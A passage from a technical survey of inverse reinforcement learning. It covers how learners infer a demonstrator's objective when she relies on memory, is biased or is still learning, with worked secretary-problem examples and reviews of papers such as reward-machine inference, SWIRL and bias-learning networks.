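Suppose the searcher follows the third-candidate rule on 95% of her decisions and does the opposite on the other 5%. These errors keep the fitted rewards finite. If she passes over a third candidate by mistake, she tries to take the next one. The table shows the Boltzmann fit with $\beta=10$ in the enlarged process with five applicants, next to the chance that the candidate is the best of the five.

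| Position | Chance of being the best | Fitted reward for a second candidate | Fitted reward for a third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.29 | 0.29 |

The fit reproduces her acceptance rates exactly, but at every position it makes a third candidate worth 0.59 more than a second candidate who is just as likely to be the best. It also makes third candidates less valuable the later they come, even though their chance of being the best rises. Under this reward, she likes third candidates for their own sake.

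If she really wants the best applicant, an assistant that optimises this reward does no better than she does when she makes no slips. It takes the third candidate every time and wins with probability 0.292. The cruder fit, which ignored her memory, led to a cutoff that wins more often. The assistant is worse with the better model of her behaviour because that model no longer treats her counting as noise.

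The enlarged model is clearly better at predicting her choices. If the learner lets the reward depend on the count alone, it will correctly predict that she still takes the third candidate when there are twenty applicants, which it could not do with the reward fitted to positions. The enlarged model would probably also help the learner recognise searchers, though Qiao and Beling did not test this. Two searchers who count to different numbers choose differently in the enlarged process however much data accumulates, whereas in the small process the learner can end up inferring the same preferences for both.

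A learner can't avoid the false objective by enlarging the state while keeping the reward a function of position. At position 5, rejecting is worth zero whatever the history, so accepting has the same advantage in all seven states there. From position 4, another candidate appears with probability 1/5 whatever the history, so the four states there also have the same values. The same argument applies at each earlier position. The three standard behaviour models compute choice probabilities from these values, so they predict the same acceptance rate for second and third candidates at the same position. The best fit is therefore the same as before, with the rates pooled.

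### When memory belongs in the reward

In the secretary problem, neither the count nor the previous candidate's position changes the chance that the current candidate is the best. When the added facts are relevant to the payoff, enlarging the state can recover the right objective. For example, if the searcher sees the candidates' values and the learner doesn't, adding those values to the state would fix the model, because a candidate with a high value is more likely to be the best.

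A mouse's best choice can depend on what it remembers. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* analyses an experiment in which a mouse repeatedly chooses between two ports. One gives water with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and after each trial they swap with probability 0.02. After a long run of rewards at one port, the chance that it is still the better one is about 89% after one failure, 65% after two and 33% after three, so a mouse that wants only water should leave after the third failure in a row. This rule depends on past outcomes although the reward doesn't, so a learner that adds recent outcomes to the state can explain it with a reward for water alone. The study instead places the memory in the choice rule. It fits controllers with a few internal states to 126 recorded trajectories, and compares different numbers of internal states by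 how well they predict another 33.

Sometimes the objective itself refers to the past. A manager whose firm penalises her for hiring before she has turned down two good applicants has a reason to prefer third candidates. In *Generalized Inverse Planning*, Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020) argue that many ordinary tasks have objectives of this kind. They use an example from Michael Littman and colleagues, in which an agent should reach a goal without first hitting a bad state. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty on the bad state must exceed 0.16 to produce this behaviour when one of the transition probabilities is 0.1, and 0.48 when it is 0.3. A learner that inferred a penalty of 0.3 in the first environment would therefore get the wrong behaviour in the second. The instruction "avoid the bad state until you reach the goal" gives the right behaviour in both, but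 it refers to the order of events.

Xie and colleagues therefore fit a reward that depends on the order of states. They look for a score that rises along each demonstration, and reward a state according to how its score compares with the scores of the states before it. They mainly apply this to folding clothes, where people usually fold in the sleeves before folding the garment in half.

The learner can't determine from the searcher's records alone whether she is like the mouse, the manager or neither, because the enlarged process fits her behavior in each case. The methods that follow infer what kind of memory the demonstrator uses, and most of them assume that this memory belongs to the reward.

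### Inferring a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads one label at a time, such as "another candidate" or "hired". After each label, it moves to its next internal state and outputs a reward. For the searcher who takes the third candidate, three internal states are enough, representing one, two, or at least three candidates so far. The label "hired" yields a reward of 1 in the third state and 0 in the other two.

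Topper and colleagues infer such machines from behaviour alone. They combine the environment's state with the machine's internal state, which turns a history-dependent reward into an ordinary MDP. The learner doesn't know the machine, so it keeps the sequence of labels that came before each recorded decision. For every machine it considers, it does the following:

1. It runs the recorded labels through the machine to find the internal state at each decision.
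2. It solves the combined MDP for the optimal Q-values.
3. It computes the probability of the recorded decisions under the Boltzmann model.
4. It multiplies this by a prior that favours machines in which most labels yield no reward and leave the internal state unchanged.

Even with only three internal states, three labels and two possible rewards, there are about ten million possible machines. Topper and colleagues search them by simulated annealing, which changes the current machine at random and usually keeps the change if the new machine is more probable. Early in the search it also accepts many changes that make the machine less probable, to avoid getting stuck, and it becomes stricter as the search proceeds. Changing one entry at a time was not enough to escape poor solutions, so the program starts by changing about half the entries at once.

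The tests used three simulated grids. In the first, the demonstrator had to reach a charging station without touching lava, and had to dry off first if it got wet. In the second, it carried coffee to an office. The third offered weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2. A program trained on the inferred machine earned as much reward as the demonstrator on the first grid (1.0) and more on the other two (0.68 against 0.55, and 2.0 against 1.37). It could do better because the demonstrator made random mistakes.

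These are good results for a demonstrator who satisfies the assumptions, as the simulated ones did. They approximately optimised a reward machine, and the learner knew the number of internal states and the possible reward values. The scores come from the same grids as the demonstrations, so a false machine that led to the same behaviour would have scored equally well. In practice, the number of internal states matters because a machine with only two must be in the same state at the third candidate as at the first or the second, so it can't represent her rule. The labels matter too, because if they mark only candidates, no machine can count the non-candidates between them.

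### Scoring task specifications

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and Sanjit Seshia restrict the reward further. A task specification is a set of complete histories that count as success, and the reward is 1 for histories in the set and 0 for all others. They point out that a learner can't know in advance which parts of the history to put into the state, because that depends on the reward it is trying to infer. So they start with the full history in the state, which produces a tree that branches at every decision and chance event. They then compress the tree by removing decisions that make no difference to success and merging branches with identical futures. The compressed tree grows at most in proportion to the length of the task.

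In the secretary problem, a learner given the specification "hire the third candidate or a later one" needs to track only the position and whether the current candidate is the third or later. With 80 applicants, this reduces the $2^{79}$ histories to 158 states.

The method then scores each specification with the maximum causal entropy model, setting the noise so that the model succeeds as often as the demonstrator did. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tried it on six demonstrations on an 8-by-8 grid, where the task was to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava and, after stepping in water, dry off first. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping. They compared all eight combinations of these three conditions. The full task scored highest, with a log-likelihood 27 above that of an agent moving at random. The runner-up, which omitted the lava condition, scored 15 above, so the demonstrations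 were about 160,000 times as likely under the full task. Each compressed tree took at most two seconds to build.

The eight candidate specifications were chosen by hand, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to search for others. Even a good choice of specifications can't prevent the learner from going wrong when the demonstrator follows a rule of thumb. Suppose the searcher who takes the third candidate wants the best one, and the learner compares "hire the best" with "hire the third candidate". She hires the best candidate in 29% of searches, and the model can match that rate only by choosing almost at random. She hires the third candidate in 38% of searches, which is every search with at least three candidates, so under that specification the model predicts nearly every decision. After 100 searches, the data favour the false specification by a factor of more than $10^{40}$, which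 no reasonable prior could overturn.

### Goals that switch

Animals observed over long periods don't pursue one goal throughout. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, developed a method called SWIRL for such recordings. It treats a recording as a series of episodes, each governed by a hidden mode with its own reward, such as seeking water or returning home. History enters in two ways:

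- The next mode depends on the present mode and on where the animal is. A mouse that has just drunk and is still near the water is likely to turn to something else, while one that has been away for some time may be thirsty again.
- Within a mode, the reward and the policy depend on the last $L$ states and not only on the present one.

The modes and rewards are both hidden, so the learner alternates between two steps. It first estimates how probable each mode is at each moment, given the current rewards. It then adjusts the rewards and the switching probabilities to make the recorded behaviour more likely, weighting each moment by those estimates. It uses the maximum entropy approach to adjust the rewards.

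Ke and colleagues report that SWIRL did better than models without history dependence on simulated data and two sets of animal recordings. Their claim that it is the first IRL method with history-dependent policies and rewards is too strong, since the work on specifications and reward machines had already inferred history-dependent rewards, though from artificial demonstrators.

A window of the last $L$ states is a simple form of memory, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with $L$, whereas a counter adds only a few states. For a searcher who takes the third candidate, a window of two candidates is enough, because the previous candidate's position determines her choice. A searcher who takes the fourth candidate needs a window of three.

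Hidden modes add another way to misread her. SWIRL can reproduce the third-candidate rule with two modes and no window. She starts in a mode in which she dislikes hiring anyone, leaves it after rejecting a candidate at position 2 or later, and then wants to hire whoever comes next. With a reward machine, the same searcher has one constant wish, to hire a third candidate. Someone helping her would act differently under these two accounts if, say, she asked for help halfway through a search. Both accounts are wrong if she wants the best applicant.

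### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some demonstrators remember earlier searches as well as earlier applicants. Goldstein and colleagues' online players, for instance, changed their stopping rules over their first few games. The state could include the number of games played, but then each person would provide only one game per policy. It is better to make an assumption about how people improve and treat the improvement as evidence.

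Alexis Jacq and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning from a Learner*. They assume that a demonstrator moves from policy $\pi_k$ to $\pi_{k+1}$ by working out what each action would be worth if she went on following $\pi_k$, and then choosing better actions with exponentially higher probability. The new policy therefore reveals the values of actions under the old one, and the two together determine the reward up to potential shaping:

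$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[D\left(\pi_k(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_{k+1}(\cdot\mid s')\right)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of noise and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ.

An example with five applicants shows why this matters. Suppose a searcher wants only the best applicant and at first decides on every candidate by tossing a coin. After each block of searches she updates as described, with $\alpha=0.1$. (The values here omit the bonus for randomising that Jacq and colleagues include, to keep the arithmetic simple.) If she keeps tossing coins, rejecting a candidate at position 2 is worth only 0.256, because she will probably waste her later chances. Accepting is worth 0.4, so in the second block she accepts there 81% of the time. By then she handles later candidates well, which raises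 the value of waiting to 0.432, so in the third block she accepts there only 42% of the time.

A learner that fits the Boltzmann model to the second block alone, assuming she has finished learning, infers that hiring is worth 0.66 at position 2 and 0.49 at position 1, when the true values are 0.4 and 0.2. This makes her seem fonder of early hires than she is. A learner that models how she updates adds the log-odds in the second block, divided by 10, to the value of waiting in the first block. For position 2, this gives 0.144 + 0.256 = 0.4, the true value.

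Giorgia Ramponi and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the demonstrator improves in smaller steps, adjusting the parameters of her policy a little at a time in the direction that raises her expected reward fastest. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this direction is a linear function of the weights, so the learner can estimate the weights from the observed parameter changes by least squares. Kavinayan Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, deal with the shortage of data at each stage by grouping trajectories from nearby times, estimating a policy for each group, and fitting a reward to the sequence of policies.

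All three methods assume that the demonstrator improves in a known way, rather than that she is optimal. Computer programs often improve this way, but people may not. In Goldstein and colleagues' study, players who stopped too early and won by luck were more likely to stop too early again, so their next policy reflected luck as well as the value of their actions. A method that treated this change as an improvement would wrongly infer that they like stopping early.

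### Robots that imitate people

The demonstrator's memory is also an issue in robotics, where engineers train robots to copy recorded human demonstrations directly, without inferring a reward. Most of these programs receive only the last one or two camera frames. They predict a sequence of actions, carry out several without looking again, and then make a new prediction. This helps, which is puzzling because a robot that looks more often should correct its errors sooner.

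Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute the benefit mainly to the demonstrators' memory. They call human experts "inevitably non-Markovian", even when the experts try not to be. People pause, try repeatedly to line things up, and follow plans the camera doesn't show.

To test this, they wrote a program that assembles a piece of furniture in simulation using only the two latest states. They made a second version with humanlike habits, such as waiting up to 16 steps before moving on and repeating an alignment a fixed number of times. Robots that learned from the first version did best when they made a new observation after every action. Robots that learned from the second, or from a person, did best when they carried out several actions between observations. In three other simulated tasks, replacing human demonstrators with Markovian programs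 had the same effect.

Robots that had short memories and took a new observation after every action often failed by hovering over a part, repeating the alignment and never picking it up. To see why, suppose a demonstrator always waits exactly 16 steps. A robot that can't tell how long it has waited can at best move on with probability 1/16 at each step. It waits 16 steps on average, like the demonstrator, but 13% of its pauses last more than 32 steps and 5% more than 48. The theorem that a policy without memory can match any demonstrator's average frequencies still holds, but matching them doesn't ensure success when the task has a time limit, because success then depends on the length of each pause.

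The usual explanation for carrying out several actions at a time is that it reduces compounding errors, in which small mistakes take the robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the furniture task by adding demonstrations and by having the expert correct failed attempts, and both changed the best number of actions only slightly. With just 100 demonstrations, however, even robots trained on the Markovian expert did best with four actions at a time, so compounding errors matter when data are scarce.

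Their remedy is to enlarge the state with past frames. With 200 human demonstrations and the last 16 or 20 frames as input, robots did best when they took a new observation after every one or two actions. The gain from a longer memory can be small and depends on having enough demonstrations. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with humanlike habits, the best long-memory robot succeeded in 93.2% of attempts and the best two-frame robot in 90.6%. With only 200 from that program, long-memory robots still did worse if they took new observations very often.

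## Modelling the demonstrator's biases and limits

Adding memory to the state let a learner predict the searcher who always takes the third candidate, but the learner still inferred that she prefers third candidates. The learner's model treated her as a nearly optimal planner, so it had to explain every regularity in her choices by her reward. The alternative is to model her planning as faulty and infer the fault together with the reward.

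*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long tasks take, so she probably wanted to finish on time. A learner that treats her mistakes as random noise can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish on time, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

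### Inverting an imperfect planner

Let $b$ stand for everything that makes the demonstrator's planning imperfect, such as her noise level, her false beliefs or her impatience. An imperfect planner turns a reward $R$ and a bias $b$ into a policy $\pi_{R,b}$. Given the recorded decisions $D$, the joint posterior is

$$P(R,b\mid D)\propto P(R)\,P(b)\prod_t\pi_{R,b}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

To compute the posterior over rewards and biases, the learner runs the imperfect planner for each reward and bias it considers, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It then multiplies the probabilities of the recorded decisions and weights the result by the prior. The transition probabilities cancel out of the posterior, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) show in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, but the planner still uses them. If the demonstrator has false beliefs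 about the environment, the planner has to use her beliefs instead of the true probabilities.

With two or three unknowns, the learner can try every combination on a grid. With more, it has to sample. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw a reward and a noise level from the prior, solve the MDP, and compare the probability of the record under the new pair with its probability under the current one. The sampler moves to the new pair if the record is more probable under it, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. The share of time it spends at each pair approximates the posterior. (Their printed algorithm also divides by the prior density, which would cancel the prior. The plain ratio is the right one when the proposals come from the prior.)

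Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the reward and the planner are both unconstrained, any reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner therefore has to fix the reward, fix the form of the bias, or use some tasks where the demonstrator's goal is known.

### A searcher who starts too early

Suppose an experimenter pays a searcher only for hiring the best of five applicants, and the learner takes this payoff as known. The learner assumes that she aims for the best cutoff, which rejects the first two applicants, but that her actual cutoff comes $d$ applicants too early. On each decision there is also an unknown probability, the slip rate, that she does the opposite of what she intended.

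In ten searches she makes 18 decisions. She rejects the first applicant nine times and accepts once. She accepts four of the five candidates she meets at position 2, and all three she meets later. The learner can count how many of these decisions would have to be slips under each value of $d$. The posterior in the last column assumes equal prior probabilities for the three values.

| Applicants too early, $d$ | Intended rule | Slips among 18 decisions | Posterior |
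|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reject two | 5 | 1.7% |
| 1 | Reject one | 2 | 97.9% |
| 2 | Take the first applicant | 10 | 0.3% |

With $m$ slips and a slip rate of $\varepsilon$, the likelihood is $\varepsilon^m(1-\varepsilon)^{18-m}$. If every slip rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, averaging over them gives $1/\left(19\binom{18}{m}\right)$. Stopping one applicant too soon is therefore 56 times as probable as not being early at all. If $d=1$, her slip rate has a posterior mean of 15%. If the learner had known in advance that the rate was 10%, the factor would have been 729, so not knowing the rate makes the evidence much weaker.

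Ten searches are enough to determine her bias because the payoff is fixed. If the learner also allows for a private cost of interviews, a cost of 0.05 fits her decisions equally well, as shown earlier. If the learner's prior makes a mistake three times as likely as such a cost, its posterior will have the same ratio even after ten thousand searches.

### Fixing the payoff and inferring the limits

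In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) generalize the approach of fixing the reward. They divide the factors that produce behaviour into normative ones, which the analyst fixes, and descriptive ones, which the analyst infers. Ordinary IRL fixes perfect rationality and infers the reward. They argue that an investigator can often state the reward, such as the average cost of a wrong diagnosis, and wants to know how far real decisions fall short of the best ones under that reward.

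Their example agent has three limits. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely it sticks to a default policy $\tilde\pi$, such as a clinical guideline, because it chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\tilde\pi(a)\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$. The parameter $\beta$ (no relation to the Boltzmann $\beta$) sets its optimism. The agent weights each possible description of the environment by $\exp(K/\beta)$, where $K$ is the value it would obtain if that description were true. A small positive $\beta$ makes it strongly favour descriptions that would give it a higher value, and a very large one makes it neutral. The third parameter, $\eta$, sets the penalty for surprising changes of belief.

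In one simulated diagnosis task, patients are equally likely to be ill or healthy, and each test is right 70% of the time. Each test reduces the reward by 1, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. An unbiased agent declares a patient ill after three positive tests in a row, when the probability of illness is 93%. One biased agent was too optimistic about the tests, and another evaluated the evidence correctly but required less of it. Both declared a patient ill after two positive tests, when the true probability is 84%.

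Bayesian IRL that assumed perfect rationality inferred similar payoffs for the two agents. It estimated that the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 2.70 times the reward for a right one for the optimistic agent, and 2.60 times for the other agent, when the true ratio was 3.60. With the payoffs fixed, the analysis recovered the agents' different biases from 1,000 simulated trajectories. This was a favourable test, because the agents deviated from rationality in exactly the ways the model allows.

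Jarrett and colleagues also analysed records of 1,737 patients from an Alzheimer's disease study in which clinicians decided whether to order a brain scan. They fixed the cost of a scan at 1 and the reward for reaching 90% certainty at 2.5. The estimate of $\beta$ was 3.86 across all patients, about 602 for carriers of a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They conclude that clinicians are less optimistic about the higher-risk groups. However, optimism depends on $1/\beta$, which is below 0.002 for all three groups, so clinicians look practically neutral in each and the order of the three estimates means little.

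The result describes the demonstrator's errors relative to a payoff that the investigator chose. Jarrett and colleagues call this an "as-if" interpretation and don't claim that it explains how clinicians actually think. Fixing the payoff also reverses the usual risk of IRL, because the method can now mistake a preference for a bias. If clinicians order fewer scans because their patients find them distressing, and the payoff leaves out that distress, their legitimate concern will look like a bias.

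### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences and biases together, for biases whose form they knew. They described an agent by its utilities, its beliefs about the world, its noise level, a discount rate $k$, and its type, naive or sophisticated. A time-inconsistent agent discounts hyperbolically, multiplying the utility of an outcome $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, which can make it plan one thing and then do another. A naive agent expects its future self to share its present view of the options, while a sophisticated one correctly predicts that it will be tempted.

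Suppose someone walks towards a vegetarian café, reaches a doughnut shop after 8 steps and goes in, although the café is only 2 steps further. With $k=1$ and no noise, a naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for the café if the café's utility divided by 11 exceeds the doughnuts' utility divided by 9. At the shop door, it gives in if the doughnuts' utility is more than a third of the café's. The café is therefore worth between 1.22 and 3 times as much to the agent as the doughnuts. A learner that assumed consistent planning would have to conclude that the agent prefers the doughnuts and explain the route in some other way.

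Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid, and computed the posterior exactly by running the planner for every combination of values. In one test, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, and on the café trip it took a long detour around a doughnut shop. The posterior probability that it preferred the café was 0.59, because the detour looks like a way to avoid temptation. The probability rose when they made high noise less likely in the prior. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

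They then compared the model with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the experiment doesn't show that a majority of people would agree with the model. In a second experiment, 71 people wrote explanations of a single trip without knowing what the agent believed. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for people and the model, with false beliefs and plain preferences both more plausible than time inconsistency. These experiments test whether the inferences seem natural to people, but not whether they are correct, because the agents were drawings with no preferences.

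This approach yields an objective, or at least a distribution over objectives, for someone who has false beliefs or gives in to temptation, but it requires the right list of possible biases. Shah and colleagues point out that a learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the graduate student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy them again.

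Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a known bias can also help the learner. *Human irrationality* gives the example of an agent near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger one, so its choice shows the learner which reward is larger.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues asked whether a learner could work without being given a list of biases. They represented the demonstrator's planner by a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The learner can train the network on examples, then adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the observed one.

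They had to replace the list with other assumptions, one of which is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Under this assumption, demonstrations from several environments can distinguish explanations that demonstrations from a single environment can't. For example, suppose the searcher starts accepting applicants one position too early, however many applicants there are, and is offered searches of three lengths.

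| Applicants | Best cutoff | Her cutoff | Interview costs that would make her cutoff optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.015 to 0.104 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.025 to 0.045 |
| 20 | 7 | 6 | 0.004 to 0.010 |

Searches of two lengths narrow the range of possible interview costs but don't rule out a constant cost. With the third length, no constant cost fits, because someone whose interviews cost 0.025 or more would reject at most three of twenty applicants. As with a change in the prize, this conclusion assumes that her preferences stay the same from one search to the next.

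Assuming that the demonstrator is consistent isn't enough to identify her reward, since maximising a reward and minimising its opposite produce the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two assumptions. In one version, they assumed that the learner is given the reward in some tasks, and they trained the network on those first. In the other, the learner is given no rewards, but they assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

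The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares, and 8,000 demonstrations for each kind of demonstrator. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with their rewards. There were six basic kinds of demonstrator: optimal, short-sighted, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, and overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each also had a noisy version. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner earns by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives results when the neural network is replaced with a nearly exact planner that treats the demonstrator as optimal.

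| Demonstrator | Bias learned, some rewards known | Bias learned, no rewards known | Boltzmann assumed | Optimality assumed | Optimality assumed, exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 89.5 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 86.9 | 88.5 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| Noisy | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 98.5 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 47.7 |

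On average, learning the demonstrator's bias gained 7 to 10 points over assuming the Boltzmann model. Shah and colleagues say that the loss from using a neural network as the planner dwarfs this gain. For the optimal demonstrator, that loss was about 10 points, so it seems to cancel the gain rather than dwarf it.

Ignoring the demonstrators' systematic biases did surprisingly little harm. For the five biased demonstrators without noise, the exact planner that ignored their biases averaged 95%, against 87% for the network that learned them with some rewards known. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a learner only has to find the best square, and a biased demonstrator usually reaches it eventually. Mistaking a noisy demonstrator for an optimal one did much more damage. Ignoring bias would probably do more harm in a task where the objective depends on more than one best place.

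Their ablation is the most useful result for anyone trying to infer a demonstrator's objective. When they trained the network and the rewards together without first teaching the network to plan optimally, planning with the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version best predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids with the same rewards and different walls, getting 72% right compared with 62–64% for the two main versions. Selecting a model by its held-out predictions would therefore have favoured the one whose inferred rewards were nearly useless.

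The method can in principle handle any consistent bias, and it returns an objective for each task. But it needs thousands of demonstrations, each a full policy, and here they all came from simulated demonstrators. In the secretary problem, an experimenter could make the rewards known in some rounds by paying the searcher for choosing the best applicant. The experimenter could then learn how her rule departs from the optimum and apply the correction to rounds where her aims are unknown. But if interviews bore her, they will bore her in the paid rounds too, and the learner would count the boredom as part of her bias.

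### Short planning horizons

A person may also look only a few steps ahead. A learner can model this with a smaller discount factor, which it infers along with the reward. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study several experts who share one reward but plan over different, unknown horizons. When the discount factors are unknown, more rewards fit the experts' behaviour. Their algorithms look for a single reward and a separate discount factor for each expert that together reproduce all the experts' policies.

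Suppose two searchers both want to hire the best of five applicants and both reject the first. One accepts a candidate at position 2 and the other doesn't. If they share this payoff and interviews carry no penalty, they must differ in patience. The one who waits must have a discount factor per interview above about 0.955, and the one who accepts must have a factor between about 0.65 and 0.955. This inference depends on the shared reward, because if the searchers differ in how much they dislike interviews, the learner will mistake a difference in taste for a difference in foresight.

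A shorter horizon can also improve IRL for a reason that has nothing to do with the demonstrator. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who is optimal for a discount factor $\gamma_0$, and ask which factor $\hat\gamma$ the learner should use when it has only $N$ observed decisions. They bound the value lost by the learner's policy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

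$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ the number of states and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ the number of policies that can be optimal at $\hat\gamma$. A longer horizon allows more policies, so a learner with little data overfits, which raises the first term. A shorter horizon makes the learner's policy too short-sighted, which raises the second.

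The bound explains the trade-off but guarantees very little. With $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\hat\gamma=0.9$, the second term alone is $90R_{\max}$, and no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$. The claim that the number of potentially optimal policies grows with the horizon holds only if the learner knows which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. Otherwise, any policy is optimal at every discount factor under a reward of 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for the rest.

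The experiments are more convincing. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid with 10 random environments each, and counted the states in which the learner's policy differed from the expert's. They fitted a reward with each of 20 discount factors on 80% of the data, and kept the factor whose policy made the fewest errors on the rest. The best factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data, and this procedure found one nearly as good.

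The expert's discount factor was 0.99 throughout, so the inferred horizon is a property of the data and the fitting method. A factor of 0.9 could best predict a patient searcher's held-out decisions, and the reward fitted with it is a means to a better policy. Measuring how far ahead a person looks requires a design more like that of Yao and colleagues.

### Demonstrations that are only acceptable

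The methods above need a model of the demonstrator's faults, or enough data to learn one. Other methods avoid this requirement by assuming less about the demonstrations. Focused satisficing, an imitation learning approach presented at IJCAI 2025, assumes only that the demonstrations are acceptable to the person who gave them. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

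This reveals little about anyone's objective, since many rewards make the same behaviour acceptable, but it can be enough to help. Suppose the searcher who accepts the third candidate cares only about winning and avoiding interviews, in unknown proportions. She wins 29.2% of the time and conducts 4.54 interviews on average, while the cutoff after two applicants wins 43.3% of the time with an average of 4.17 interviews. She should therefore prefer the cutoff whatever the proportions are, and the learner does not need to know why she counts candidates.

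The cutoff after two would win more often than the early stopper's rule but take more interviews, so the learner can't improve on her rule without knowing how she weighs extra interviews against winning. Even for the third-candidate searcher, the conclusion depends on the learner having a complete list of what she cares about.

### Demonstrations ranked from worse to better

A learner can also ask for a ranking. Daniel Brown and colleagues showed in 2019 that a program can outperform all of its demonstrators if someone ranks the demonstrations. The learner fits a reward under which better-ranked trajectories earn more in total, and then optimises it. Jarrett and colleagues call this family of methods preference extrapolation. If $R(h)$ is the total reward of trajectory $h$, the usual model for the probability that a judge ranks $h_j$ above $h_i$ is

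$$P(h_i\prec h_j)=\frac{\exp R(h_j)}{\exp R(h_i)+\exp R(h_j)} .$$

The demonstrators can have any fault, including reliance on memory, because the formula does not depend on how they chose their actions. The judge takes the place of the near-optimal agent, so the learner needs a model of the judge's errors instead of the demonstrators'.

Suppose a judge ranks three searchers by how often they win. One always takes the first applicant and wins 20% of the time, the third-candidate searcher wins 29.2%, and the early stopper wins 41.7%. A reward for hiring the best applicant reproduces this ranking, and optimising it leads to the cutoff after two, which beats all three. But a reward for hiring any candidate except the first applicant also reproduces the ranking, since the three do so in 0%, 38% and 80% of searches. Its optimal policy is the early stopper's own rule, so a learner that picked this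 reward would not improve on the best demonstrator. The ranking leads to a better policy only if the learner happens to choose a reward that extrapolates in the right direction.

Brown and colleagues later produced rankings without a judge by adding noise to an imitation of the demonstrator and assuming that more noise makes the behaviour worse. This assumption holds for the third-candidate searcher, who wins more often than the 24.6% achieved by tossing a coin at every candidate. It fails for the searcher who always takes the first applicant, because tossing the coin would win more often. It is much weaker than assuming near-optimality, but it still requires the demonstrator to be better than chance.

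### Demonstrators who only have to improve

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, also relax the standard assumption, letting the demonstrator start out badly and requiring only that she learns. In one version she is "no-regret", meaning that her average shortfall per round, compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. In the other, her policy converges to the optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward in these settings, and prove that guarantees are impossible in others.

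The no-regret assumption does not require specifying how the demonstrator improves, as the methods of the previous section did. But it excludes any permanent bias, however small. A searcher who wants only the best of five applicants and always stops one applicant too soon loses an average of 0.017 per search, however many searches she makes. A learner that assumed she was no-regret would have to explain this loss by her reward, and would probably infer that she dislikes interviews.
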